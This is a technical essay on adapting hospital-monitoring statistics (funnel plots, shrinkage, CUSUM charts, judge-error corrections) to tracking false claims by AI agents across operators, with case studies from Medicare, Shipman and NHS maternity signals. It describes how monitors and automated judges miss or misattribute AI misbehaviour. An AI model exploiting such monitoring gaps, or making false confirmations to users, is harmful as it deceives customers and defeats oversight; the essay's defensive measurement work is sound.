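The squares add up to 99.4, so φ is 9.9, and the worst operator's adjusted score is 9.0/3.15, or 2.9, which is inside the 99.8% limit of 3.09. In a group of ten, no adjusted score can exceed √10, or 3.16, however bad the operator is.

The usual solution is Winsorising, which pulls in the extreme scores before estimating the spread:

1. Rank the operators by their unadjusted Z-scores.
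2. Choose a share to pull in at each end, such as 10%.
3. Replace the scores beyond those two cut-offs with the scores at the cut-offs.
4. Calculate φ or τ² from the altered scores.
5. Use the result to adjust the original scores.

In the example, −2.4 becomes −1.8 and 9.0 becomes 2.1. The squares now add up to 20.3, φ falls to 2.0, and the worst operator's adjusted score rises to 6.3.

Mainey's software manual, *Funnel Plots for Comparing Institutional Performance*, describes two ways to limit the effect of extreme values on the estimate of overdispersion. The first, used by the English regulator, Winsorises the values on the square-root scale. The second, used for the official death indicator, works on the log scale and leaves the extreme values out. By default, both treat 10% of the units at each end as extreme.

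Neither version works if too many operators share a fault. If 30 of 200 operators use the same faulty host, their scores may be the top 15%. Winsorising the top 10% then replaces 20 of those scores with another faulty operator's score. Estimating the spread from earlier months avoids this if the fault is new.

### Operators B and C

In the case-mix example, operator B had 60 false claims against an expected 37.5. We can compare it with a new operator C (not the small one in the first table), a large company with 1,150 false claims against an expected 1,000. C has the usual mix of work and 200,000 conversations a month.

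For B, √(O/E) is 1.265 and the standard error is 0.082. For C, they are 1.072 and 0.016. With τ = 0.10, the adjusted scores are:

B: 0.265 / √(0.082² + 0.10²) = 2.05

C: 0.072 / √(0.016² + 0.10²) = 0.71

The table compares these with the other methods. For the range, the analyst accepts any O/E ratio between 0.9 and 1.1.

| Method | Z for B | Z for C |
|---|---|---|
| Chance only | 3.24 | 4.58 |
| Acceptable range | 2.65 | 1.49 |
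| φ = 3 | 1.87 | 2.64 |
| τ = 0.10 | 2.05 | 0.71 |

When the limits allow only for chance, both operators are outside the 99.8% limit, and C looks worse. With τ, B is only just outside the 95% limit and C looks ordinary. With φ, C is outside the 95% limit and B is inside it. An analyst who chose the method after seeing the results could accuse or clear either operator, so it is better to choose beforehand.

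The scores also depend on τ. If τ is 0.10, about 95% of ordinary operators have underlying ratios between 0.65 and 1.43, which is a generous range to call normal. If τ were 0.05, as it was in the 2006 data on emergency admissions, B's score would be 2.8 and C's 1.4.

One objection to clearing C is that its customers receive 150 more false confirmations a month than they would at an average operator, while B's excess is only 22.5. The adjustment makes C's excess look normal only because other operators also vary. Sheila Bird, a biostatistician who discussed Spiegelhalter's paper at the Royal Statistical Society, similarly complained that the regulator had accepted overdispersion as a nuisance when it should have tried to reduce it. She also asked whether overdispersion had fallen during the regulator's existence.

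Rating operators and reducing harm are different aims. A rating should show whether C is unusual among its peers, and a ratio of 1.15 is not unusual if ordinary operators often differ by 20%. To reduce harm, a developer needs to know where it could prevent the most false claims, so it can rank operators by excess, O − E. C would then rank far above B, and halving C's excess would prevent more false claims than eliminating B's.

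This reply is convincing only if someone uses the second list. With τ = 0.10, an operator with an expected count of 5,000 could have 3,500 extra false claims a month and still be inside the 99.8% limit. Bird's question is also a good one for a developer to ask, because if τ stays at 0.10 year after year, operators are probably not learning from those with lower rates.

### Shrinkage

A Z-score helps show whether an operator is unusual, but doesn't estimate how bad it is. The raw O/E ratio is a poor estimate of that for small operators. Ash and colleagues give the example of a hospital that treats two heart-attack patients. Its observed death rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, although the national rate is about 16% and hardly any hospital's true rate is outside 5% to 25%.

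A hierarchical model, like the two-layer one behind the empirical Bayes variance, gives a more stable estimate by pulling each operator's own ratio towards the group average. This pull, called shrinkage, is stronger when there is less data.

With τ = 0.10 on the square-root scale, the true ratios have a standard deviation of about 0.20, and a variance of 0.04. The estimate is then:

Estimate = λ × O/E + (1 − λ) × 1, where λ = 0.04 / (0.04 + 1/E)

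This is the same as adding 25 outcomes to both counts:

Estimate = (O + 25) / (E + 25)

| Operator | O | E | O/E | λ | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A very small operator | 4 | 1 | 4.00 | 0.04 | 1.12 |
| B | 60 | 37.5 | 1.60 | 0.60 | 1.36 |
| C | 1,150 | 1,000 | 1.15 | 0.98 | 1.15 |

The very small operator has four times as many false claims as expected, but its estimate is only about 1.1, because an operator with only one expected false claim provides very little evidence. B's ratio falls from 1.6 to about 1.4. C's ratio hardly changes, so its 15% excess is almost certainly real. Its adjusted Z-score is only 0.7 because differences of that size are ordinary among operators.

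Shrinkage also accounts for regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by less extreme ones. If B's work and agent stay the same, the best forecast for next month is 1.36 × 37.5, or 51 false claims, rather than 60. Without this forecast, B's managers might credit a drop from 60 to 51 to whatever they had changed.

Shrinkage can have a large effect on real data. *Cross-classified Multilevel Analysis of Individual Heterogeneity and Discriminatory Accuracy (MAIHDA)* covers 43,247 heart-attack patients at 68 Swedish hospitals. The hospitals' crude death rates ranged from 3.45% to 17.32%, and a hierarchical model narrowed the range to 6.27–12.21%.

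### How shrinkage hid poor results at small hospitals

Shrinkage can also mislead, as it did on Hospital Compare, a website run by Medicare, the American public health insurer for older people. From 2007, the site published death rates after heart attacks, using a hierarchical model that shrank every hospital's rate towards the same national average. Silber (2019), in *When Public Reporting Misleads the Public*, calculated that a hospital's own record had a weight of only about 0.05 among the smallest fifth of hospitals. Even at very large hospitals, the weight was generally below 0.5.

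Shrinking small hospitals' death rates towards the overall average would be reasonable if small hospitals were average as a group, but they were not. In a study of 208,157 heart-attack patients at 3,629 hospitals, *The Hospital Compare mortality model and the volume-outcome relationship* (Silber and colleagues, 2010) found that the risk of death was 50% higher in the smallest fifth of hospitals than in the largest fifth. Yet the Hospital Compare model classified thousands of small hospitals as average.

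George, Ročková and colleagues (2015), in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, traced the mistake to the target of the shrinkage. Any one small hospital has too little data to contradict a prediction that it is average, but the combined data on all small hospitals clearly contradict the prediction that they are average. They proposed checking such a model by comparing its predicted total for a group of hospitals with the actual total. They also fitted models that shrank each hospital's estimate towards those of hospitals with a similar number of patients, and tested the predictions on six months of data they had held back.

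The new models predicted better. In one comparison, 28% of patients at the smallest fifth of hospitals died within 30 days, compared with 20% of similar patients at the largest fifth. Medicare's method would have estimated 23% for the small hospitals, while the new models estimated 28% or 29%.

Hospitals' ratings changed even more. Medicare's model classified 30 of 4,396 hospitals as having high mortality, and the most detailed of the new models classified 1,028 that way. Medicare's model rated all 1,116 hospitals in the quarter with the fewest patients as average, but the new one rated 906 of them as having high mortality. Those 906 ratings depend heavily on the performance of similar hospitals, so they are weak evidence about any one hospital.

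Ash and colleagues, a committee of statisticians whose work Medicare supported, defended hierarchical models but made it a top priority to evaluate different targets for different kinds of hospital. They were more cautious about using the number of patients to set the target, for three reasons:

- A good small hospital would suffer for the poor results of the others.
- Low volume may be a consequence of poor quality, if patients avoid a bad hospital.
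- Small hospitals may look worse because the risk adjustment fits them badly, since large hospitals contribute most of the data.

They suggested that volume from earlier years would be less problematic, as would fixed characteristics such as the number of beds.

The link between volume and mortality is well supported, and the dispute is mainly about how to use it. *Hospital volume and 30-day mortality* (2010), by Ross, Normand (a member of the committee) and colleagues, found that higher volume went with lower mortality for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia.

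Silber answers the worry about good small hospitals by arguing that shrinking estimates towards those of similar hospitals is more accurate on average, whereas Medicare's method makes every small hospital look average, however good or bad it is. He suggests telling patients that a hospital is too small for a stable estimate but that similar hospitals have done poorly. That seems right for a patient choosing a hospital, but it would be much harder to justify penalising a hospital on the same evidence.

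The same mistake could easily occur with AI operators. Suppose 50 small operators each have 400 conversations a month, with 2 false claims expected, and all make false claims at twice the normal rate. Together they make about 200 false claims against an expected 100, which is overwhelming evidence of a problem. But shrinkage towards the overall average gives them a typical estimate of (4 + 25)/(2 + 25), or 1.07 times the normal rate. These estimates predict about 107 false claims for the group instead of 200, so the check that George and colleagues proposed would reveal the error.

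Shrinking these operators towards their own group's average would fix the estimates. The developer could form these groups by size, by host, or by the template operators used to write their instructions. But the expected count should not depend on the group, because that could hide a faulty host, just as adjusting for instructions can hide badly written ones. Both sides of the Medicare dispute agree that hospital characteristics should not affect the expected count.

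## Monitoring over time: has an operator or the model changed?

The methods described so far use one month's data. They can show that an operator's rate is high, but not whether it has risen, and they miss a model update that makes all operators worse on the same day. Monitoring over time can detect both changes, as well as an excess too small to stand out in any single month.

### Three comparisons

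Spiegelhalter describes three ways to judge the same series of Z-scores. A regulator can compare a hospital with its own past, with the other hospitals now, or with the worst level that it considers just tolerable. Each comparison adjusts the month's ordinary Z-score, z, in a different way:

Own past: z − θ

Other operators: z / √(1 + τ²)

Just tolerable: z − 2τ

Here θ is the operator's usual Z-score and τ is the standard deviation of the operators' underlying Z-scores. The formulas assume that each monthly score has a standard deviation of 1 from chance alone. For operators with 50 expected false claims, the earlier τ of 0.10 on the square-root scale equals 1.41 on this scale.

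Consider two new operators, F and G, each with 50 expected false claims a month.

| Operator | Usual count | Count now | Against own past | Against others | Against just tolerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 40 | 58 | 2.6 | 0.6 | −1.7 |
| G | 82 | 82 | 0 | 2.3 | 1.1 |

Operator F has become much worse, but its earlier record was so good that it still looks ordinary compared with its peers. Operator G's customers receive far more false claims than F's, but comparing G with its own past would not reveal the problem because G has not changed.

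Suppose a model update raises the average operator's count from 50 to 65. Each operator's score against its own past rises by about 2, while its position among the others stays the same. The total across all 200 operators rises from 10,000 to 13,000, which is about 30 standard errors, so a developer should chart the total as well as each operator. Both charts show the change only if the expected counts come from an earlier period. If the analyst recalculates the reference rates every month, E rises with O and hides the change.

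### The CUSUM

A CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up moderately bad results until they amount to strong evidence. England's regulator used this rule:

L(t) = max(0, L(t − 1) + δ(z − δ/2))

L is the running score and δ is the size of the shift the analyst wants to detect. The regulator set δ to 2, so each month adds 2(z − 1) to the score, which rises only when z is above 1. A score of 3 triggers an alert and a score of 5 triggers an alarm. Here is an operator with four fairly bad months in a row.

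| Month | False claims (50 expected) | Z | Added | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 61 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 65 | 2.0 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 69 | 2.5 | 3 | 7 |

No single month has a Z-score of 3, but the CUSUM passes the alert level in the third month and the alarm level in the fourth.

The CUSUM score is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the recent data fit an average Z-score of 2 than an average of 0. A score of 5 means that the data since the score was last zero are about 150 times as likely under the higher average. This does not mean the odds that something is wrong are 150 to 1, because the analyst checks the score every month, and each check is another chance for a false alarm.

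If the monthly scores are independent and normally distributed, an ordinary operator triggers a false alarm about once every 60 years. A simple rule that flags any month with a Z-score above 3 has almost the same false-alarm rate, so comparing the two rules is fair. The table shows how long each rule takes, on average, to detect a lasting rise at an operator with 50 expected false claims.

| Rise in the operator's rate | Average Z | CUSUM reaches 5 | One month above 3 |
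|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1 | 13 months | 44 months |
| 30% | 2 | 3 months | 6 months |

If the rate doubles, both rules nearly always detect it in the first month. Spiegelhalter similarly considers the simple rule sufficient when the shift one wants to detect is larger than about 3 standard deviations.

The floor at zero stops an operator from building up a negative total in good months that would offset later bad ones. Suppose an operator has 40 false claims a month for half a year, against 50 expected, and then its refund tool breaks and the count rises to 70. A plain running total of O − E falls to −60 and takes three bad months to return to zero. The CUSUM stays at zero during the good months and passes 5 in the second bad one. The plain total is still useful for showing how many extra outcomes have occurred, and a moving average that gives most weight to recent months better estimates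 the current rate.

### Updating after every conversation

An analyst does not have to wait for the end of the month. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, developed a CUSUM for surgery that updates after every patient and takes the patient's risk into account. If p is the predicted probability of the outcome and the analyst wants to detect a doubling of the odds, the amounts to add are:

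If the outcome occurs: log(2 / (1 + p))

If it does not: −log(1 + p)

When a surgeon's patient dies, the score rises by 0.67 if the patient's risk of death was 2%, but by only 0.36 if it was 40%. False claims are rare in every kind of conversation, so one adds almost the same amount after a short task (0.69) as after a long one (0.68). Case-mix affects the score mainly through conversations without a false claim, because an honest long conversation lowers it six times as much as an honest short one.

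The sequential probability ratio test adds up the same amounts as a CUSUM but lets the total fall below zero. It stops when the total reaches an upper limit, which indicates a problem, or a lower limit, which indicates no problem. For error rates of 1% in both directions, the limits are about +4.6 and −4.6. The test suits a question with a definite end, such as whether a new deployment is safe to expand. A CUSUM is better for indefinite monitoring, because a fault can begin at any time.

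### Bristol, Shipman and Mid Staffordshire

Scandals created the demand for these methods in Britain. One concerned children's heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, and the public inquiry into it commissioned a statistical comparison with other specialist centres. *An initial synthesis of statistical sources* (Spiegelhalter, 1999) covered operations from 1984 to 1995 and appeared four years after that period ended. *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) applied sequential tests retrospectively to data on the Bristol operations, adult heart surgery and Harold Shipman's patients.

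Shipman was a family doctor who murdered more than 200 of his patients, most of them elderly, between 1975 and 1998. A badly forged will finally exposed him. The public inquiry asked statisticians whether monitoring could have caught him earlier, and they concluded that it could have if anyone had collected and examined the data. However, a pilot study with only basic risk adjustment also flagged many other doctors, whose death rates turned out to be high for innocent reasons, such as looking after elderly patients in care homes. A CUSUM is especially vulnerable to poor case-mix adjustment because a small error repeated every month accumulates just as a real excess does. Comparing each doctor with their own past would remove such a constant error, but it could also miss someone who had been killing patients since the records began.

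At Mid Staffordshire, the monitoring worked but the response was slow. Spiegelhalter plots the trust's deaths after strokes over the 12 quarters from April 2005. They were close to the expected number at first and rose in the tenth quarter, July to September 2007. CUSUMs comparing the trust with its own past and with other trusts both reached the alert level in that quarter and the alarm level in the twelfth. Two separate surveillance systems had been signalling for several outcomes since mid-2007.

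The trust repeatedly blamed its coding of patients' records. An investigation that began in March 2008 found sustained excess mortality, particularly among emergency admissions, and many organisational failures. Careless coding can inflate a death ratio only by lowering the expected count of deaths. So an AI operator that blames its task labels for a high rate should have to show that its expected count fell.

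### Two hundred thousand charts

The English system divided patients at 160 hospital trusts into about 1,200 groups by condition and treatment, which makes nearly 200,000 possible charts. The regulator combined some groups with few patients, and the system produced about 30 alerts a quarter. Imperial College London ran a second system. *National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) reports that Imperial's system had sent monthly alerts on 122 diagnoses and procedures since 2007.

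Thresholds that suit one chart produce too many false alerts across thousands. Monitoring 20 outcomes for each of 200 ordinary operators takes 4,000 charts. Each chart reaches the alert threshold of 3 by chance about once every eight years, so each month there would be about 40 false alerts, along with five or six false alarms at the higher threshold of 5. The English regulator converted its CUSUMs to p-values so that it could apply its fixed threshold of 0.001. A developer could use higher CUSUM thresholds for most outcomes and keep 3 and 5 for the few that are most harmful.

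### England's maternity signals in 2025 and 2026

CUSUMs are still used in England. NHS England, which runs the country's public health service, gives children's heart services and paediatric intensive care as examples. It has also introduced a Maternity Outcomes Signal System (MOSS) in response to an inquiry into poor maternity care in East Kent. Spiegelhalter advised on the system's design, and NHS England's *NHS maternity signal system will spot and stop emerging safety concerns* (2025) describes its national rollout.

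MOSS counts stillbirths at full term and deaths of full-term babies within 28 days. For each maternity site it keeps a running total, for which NHS England's *Annex 4* gives this formula:

CUSUM(t) = CUSUM(t − 1) + events − k

k = (μ₁ − μ₀) / (log μ₁ − log μ₀)

Here μ₀ is the expected number of events and μ₁ is twice that. For a site with one expected death every two months, k is 0.72 a month. Three deaths in one month add 2.28 to the total, and each month without a death subtracts 0.72, but in the standard version of this chart the total cannot fall below zero.

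This version suits rare outcomes, for which monthly Z-scores are unreliable. Suppose an operator has 10,000 conversations a month and the outcome normally occurs once per 100,000 conversations. Then k is 0.14, so each occurrence adds 0.86 to the total, and that amount takes about six months to disappear. A second occurrence within five months pushes the total above 1.

MOSS's amber threshold gives a false signal once in 20 periods on average, and its red threshold once in 100. The probability that a signal is real depends on how many sites have a problem as well as on the threshold, so NHS England is mistaken when it describes an amber signal as a 95% chance that the increase is real. If the periods are months, 100 safe sites produce about five amber signals a month. If two unsafe sites also signal that month, about five of the seven signals are false.

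NHS England's *Annex 5* compares MOSS to a smoke alarm and explains that a signal does not make a site an outlier, which makes the loose thresholds easier to defend. A signal only requires local leaders to complete a safety check within eight working days. After a red signal, the total resets to zero so that the system can detect further increases, but *Annex 3* warns that this does not mean the problem has been solved.

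MOSS doesn't adjust for ethnicity or deprivation, partly because adjustment could hide unsafe care. To limit differences in case-mix, it instead leaves out premature births, whose outcomes depend more on the local population and less on the quality of care. An AI developer could monitor a narrow outcome that no ordinary mix of work would explain, such as a confirmed refund with no matching transaction.

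The evidence that MOSS works is limited. Digital Health's *NHS maternity dashboard launched to prevent tragedies* reports that, in a retrospective analysis, MOSS would have signalled at East Kent, Shrewsbury and Telford, Leeds and Nottingham, where serious failings had occurred. To interpret that result, we would also need to know how often MOSS would have signalled at safe units.

The system's first months at East Kent show how hard it is to interpret a single signal. Smith (2026), in *Women's Care Group Maternity and Neonatal Assurance Board (MNAB) Chair's Report*, told the trust's board that a January signal involved a termination of pregnancy for a genetic abnormality, which the data feed could not distinguish from other stillbirths. A red signal followed a stillbirth in March, and a rapid review that day found no significant concerns. But an independent review of stillbirths between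 June 2025 and March 2026 found that eight babies might have survived with better care, according to Patient Safety Learning's *NHS admits 'failing families' over stillbirths* (2026). It also found recurrent weaknesses, including in the management of high-risk pregnancies. Checking only the latest case could easily have missed such a pattern, whether or not the March death was one of the eight.

### Regression to the mean

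Comparing an operator with its own past is only as reliable as the baseline. Taunton and Somerset's MRSA target was based on a year with 23 infections, although the trust averaged 39 in the year before and the three years after. If the trust's underlying rate was constant, chance would produce a count of 23 or lower in only about one year in 250. But with about 170 trusts in England, one of them could easily have such a year by chance.

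The government wanted each trust to cut its infections every year by 20% of the baseline. One trust's baseline of 23 infections implied a first target of about 18. Using the previous year's count of 37 would have given a target of about 30. The trust had 41 infections that year, but its apparent deterioration from 23 to 41 was largely regression to the mean.

The same effect makes interventions look successful. Among 200 ordinary operators, each with 50 expected false claims a month, the highest monthly count is usually about 70. If the developer writes to the operator with that count, its next count will be about 50 on average, a drop of nearly 30%, even if the letter has no effect.

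Hospital data suggest that this matters in practice. In *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, the relative risk of death was 38% lower one month after an alert from Imperial's system and 52% lower after six months. But most of the fall came during the period the researchers had allowed for a trust to receive the letter and make changes. They estimated that chance alone could have caused about one alert in five, and found it hard to discern any true effect of the surveillance.

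Shrinkage can correct a baseline that looks unusually good or bad. To test whether its letters to flagged operators work, a developer could delay them for a random half of the operators with less serious flags and compare the two halves. Both halves would regress to the mean equally, so any difference between them would be due to the letters.

### When a model update arrives on different dates

If every operator receives a new model on the same day, a jump in false claims could be due to the model or to anything else that happened that day. If some operators receive it later, they show what would have happened without it. For example, if 100 operators switch on 1 March and another 100 on 1 April, the second group serves as the comparison for the first during March.

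| Group | February | March | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched on 1 March | 0.50% | 0.65% | +0.15 points |
| Still on the old model | 0.48% | 0.53% | +0.05 points |

The estimated effect of the update is the difference between the two changes:

0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10 percentage points

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It removes any constant difference between the groups, such as harder work in one group, and anything that affected both equally, such as a busy month. The analyst should calculate the uncertainty from the variation between operators, since conversations at the same operator tend to have similar outcomes. If the changes at individual operators have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.03, and an effect of 0.10 is unlikely to be due to chance. The remaining operators should get worse by a similar amount in April,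 which provides a second test.

The method assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the update. An analyst can check whether they moved together in earlier months, but this doesn't guarantee that they would have done so in March. The assumption is most likely to fail when operators choose when to switch. Those that have just had an unusually bad month may switch first, and regression to the mean will then make the new model look better than it is. A developer can avoid this by assigning the switch dates at random.

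Other changes must not coincide with the switch. If operators rewrite their instructions for the new model, the estimate combines the effects of the new instructions and the new model. The judge must also be equally accurate for both versions, because a new writing style could change how many false claims it detects. If the effect of an update grows over time, operators that switched earlier are a poor comparison for those switching now, so the analyst should compare those switching now only with operators still on the old model.

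The same calculation also applies when updates to a host's software reach customers on different dates, as happened with the serving bugs that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. Using it on operators of one language model is an adaptation, and nobody appears to have published a study that does so.

### Proposals for monitoring AI

In medicine, researchers have begun to propose formal tests for AI systems already in use. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA, the American regulator, had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They want monitoring to have known rates of false alarms and missed problems. They propose testing whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerated amount, so that a trivial decline does not count as a failure just because there is plenty of data.

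A version of the test for false claims could allow their rate to rise by 0.05 percentage points. If the rate rose from 0.50% to 0.60%, it would exceed that allowance by 0.05 points. That excess is nearly seven standard errors with 2 million conversations in each month, but only about half a standard error for one operator with 10,000. Dolin and colleagues deliberately limit their proposal to predictive models, excluding language models. They acknowledge that correct labels for new cases are often late, expensive or unavailable.

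An ordinary test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, repeated every month on new data, has a 46% chance of giving at least one false alarm in a year. "Anytime-valid" tests avoid this problem by working like a series of bets against the assumption that nothing has changed. The analyst starts with one imaginary dollar and bets on each new result at odds that would be fair if the assumption were true. If nothing has changed, the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 5%, however often the analyst checks. A CUSUM has no such guarantee, because it will give a false alarm if it runs for long enough. But in a simple betting test, the analyst can lose most of the money during a long period without change, and the test may then be slow to detect a new fault.

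*Who Drifted* (2026) uses tests of this kind to separate a change in an AI system from a change in its judge. The judge repeatedly scores a fixed set of examples that humans have already labelled. If its scores on those examples change, the judge has probably drifted. If they stay stable while scores on new work change, the system is more likely to have changed. In experiments with chatbot answers and text summaries, the rate of wrongly attributing a change to the judge stayed within the method's intended limit. The method depends on the human labels remaining valid, and the experiments did not compare many operators.

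Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, propose using CUSUM charts and sequential probability ratio tests to track how often clinicians disagree with an AI judge. Clinicians would review a random sample of cases, and the chart would signal if disagreements accumulated faster than usual. For example, an AI system that writes up medical consultations might start leaving out follow-up instructions. If the judge didn't detect the omissions, its scores would stay level while clinicians disagreed with it more often.

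A rise in disagreement could also come from a change in the judge or in the mix of patients, so Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend checking all of these after a signal. Rescoring old cases helps identify a changed judge, but only fresh reviews can show whether the judge is still reliable on current work. The proposal has not yet been tested, and unlike monitoring hospital death rates, it requires people to keep reading cases. With 200 operators, even 50 reviews per operator each month would total 10,000, so a developer would probably need to pool reviews across operators and accept that a judge's failure at one small operator could go unnoticed.

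## Measuring the outcome: when judges and reports differ between operators

All the methods so far assume that each operator's count of outcomes is correct. If operators count differently, no funnel plot or CUSUM can reveal the mistake. Medical laboratories once had this problem with cholesterol tests. Tempest-Walters describes how errors in early tests prevented valid comparisons between populations until an American government programme gave more than 500 laboratories a common reference method.

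An operator's misbehaviour count can come from an automated judge, user complaints or incident reports. Whoever writes the judge's instructions decides what the judge counts. Complaints depend on users noticing a problem and choosing to report it, and incident reports depend on staff or journalists.

### When most flags are false

Suppose the outcome really occurs in 0.1% of conversations. The judge catches 90% of these cases (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.5% of all other conversations (its false-positive rate). The flagged rate is then:

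0.001 × 0.90 + 0.999 × 0.005 = 0.59%

Only about 15% of the flags are correct, because conversations without misbehaviour, where the judge can raise a false alarm, far outnumber those with it. The table compares this operator with two others, each with 10,000 conversations.

| | Ordinary operator | Confusing subject matter | Twice the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real outcomes | 10 | 10 | 20 |
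| Real outcomes flagged | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| False positives | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Flagged rate | 0.59% | 1.09% | 0.68% |
| Share of flags that are real | 15% | 8% | 27% |
| Flagged rate compared with ordinary | 1 | 1.85 | 1.15 |

The operator with confusing subject matter might be a debt-collection company, whose agent often discusses payments that have not happened yet. The judge wrongly marks more of its honest messages as false claims, so its false-positive rate is 1%. It looks 1.85 times as bad as the ordinary operator although it behaves no differently, and its Z-score would be about 5.5. A funnel plot would flag it and miss the operator whose agent really is twice as bad, which has a Z-score of only 1.1.

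Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives a general formula for this distortion. If p is the true rate, a judge's net error for one group is:

b = false-positive rate × (1 − p) − miss rate × p

The measured difference between two groups is off by the difference between their net errors, b. If the net errors differ, the comparison is therefore wrong even when overall accuracy is high.

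Crayton tested this on six language models that answered questions about invented cities, films and scientists under six kinds of prompt. An automated scorer flagged unsupported claims. Its overall F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.92, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the prompt. With only 48 responses per prompt, chance could explain that range. A comparison of 300 matched cases gives firmer evidence. One prompt raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 percentage points when measured by the scorer but by 2.3 points when measured by the reference labels, a larger gap than chance would explain. However, the reference labels came from another language model, so Crayton's data can't establish how often the scorer or the labels were right.

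The judge's instructions also affect the measured rate. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of three commercial AI systems that write medical notes, in which changing only the judge's instruction raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. If each operator writes its own judge's instructions, comparing their rates is close to meaningless.

A judge can also miss nearly everything and still look accurate. If an outcome occurs in 0.1% of conversations, a judge that never flags anything is right 99.9% of the time. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes something similar at a company whose agent takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Its automated quality check passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. In a set of 220 conversations, the underlying judge did note a suspected bug in 125,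 but its scoring scheme had no category for faults such as a wrong shopping cart, so it filed nearly all of them under "brand voice". The quality check did not use the judge's scores anyway and responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules, so an operator relying on such a check could report a rate of zero in good faith.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for imperfect medical tests in 1978, and several recent papers apply it to language-model judges:

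True rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

For the ordinary operator, this gives the right answer:

(0.5895% − 0.5%) / (90% − 0.5%) = 0.1%

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) estimates the judge's error rates from a human-labelled calibration sample and includes the uncertainty of those estimates in the result. The method allows the outcome to be rarer or more common in the new data than in the calibration sample, but it requires the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate to be the same in both.

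The debt collector violates that condition. If an analyst applies the ordinary false-positive rate of 0.5% to it, the result is:

(1.089% − 0.5%) / (90% − 0.5%) = 0.66%

After the correction, the debt collector looks 6.6 times as bad as the ordinary operator, up from 1.85 times. The formula removed most of the ordinary operator's flags but only half of the debt collector's false ones, and it counts the other half as real.

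The same thing can happen with real data. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two small models on biology questions with known answers. One was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the other, but the judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same judge error rates put it 33.0 points behind. The judge was much worse at grading the better model's answers, and the correction magnified the resulting error.

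Analysts still sometimes have to assume that a judge's error rates are the same across the groups being compared. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares reviews of scientific papers, using a judge to decide whether two reviewers made a similar point. The study calibrated the judge on pairs that included AI reviewers, then assumed the same error rates held for pairs of human reviewers. It describes this assumption as "plausible but untested".

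Estimating error rates separately for each group removes this bias, but the estimates are often too imprecise to use. When Fiedler did this, the estimated difference between the two models was close to zero, with a 95% interval from −63.5 to +52.8 points. Another method, which starts from the human labels for each model and uses the judge mainly to refine them, got the direction right but estimated a lead of 14.9 points instead of 4.8. Crayton also corrected each prompt separately in one comparison and obtained an interval from −14.6 to +19.7 points.

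Rare outcomes make the problem worse, even with a good judge. Suppose the judge's false-positive rate is 0.5%, and people label 2,000 conversations without the outcome to estimate it. The corrected rate then has a standard error of about 0.18 percentage points, nearly twice the true rate, however many conversations the judge has scored. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 points would take about 155,000 labels for each group of operators.

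### Reading a sample from each group

It is much cheaper to have people read the flagged conversations. Suppose they read 100 random flags from ordinary operators and 100 from debt collectors, and find about 15 and 8 real outcomes. Multiplying each share by the group's flagged rate gives:

Ordinary operators: 0.59% × 15% = 0.09%

Debt collectors: 1.09% × 8% = 0.09%

The apparent difference disappears. With plenty of conversations in each group, the standard errors are only 0.02 and 0.03 points. However, the share of flags that are real depends on the group's true rate as well as on the judge, so an analyst can't use another group's share.

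Reading flagged conversations doesn't show which cases the judge missed, so Abou Mrad and colleagues also recommend reading a random sample of unflagged ones. If people read 3,000 unflagged conversations and find no cases, up to 0.1% of unflagged conversations could still contain the outcome. For a rare outcome, that could be more than half of all cases. Testing the judge on transcripts known to contain the outcome gives a more precise estimate of its sensitivity, but only if those transcripts are as hard to classify as real ones.

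*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system with some of these features. Pinterest, the image-sharing service, has used it daily for over a year to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. The system samples risky content more heavily, then reweights the results to represent all views. A language model labels the sample, and staff check its error rates on cases drawn in the same way. One daily sample provides estimates for different countries and parts of the site. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate and applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate; in the example above, it is 85%. A developer could sample conversations from groups of operators in much the same way, although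 Pinterest's countries and parts of the site are not separate operators.

Human labels also contain errors. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images. When only one image in ten showed such a cell, the students missed 51.1% of these cells on average. The majority opinion of seven students missed even more, because most of the students tended to make the same mistake. In a later field experiment, labellers missed fewer cases when half of their feedback examples were positive.

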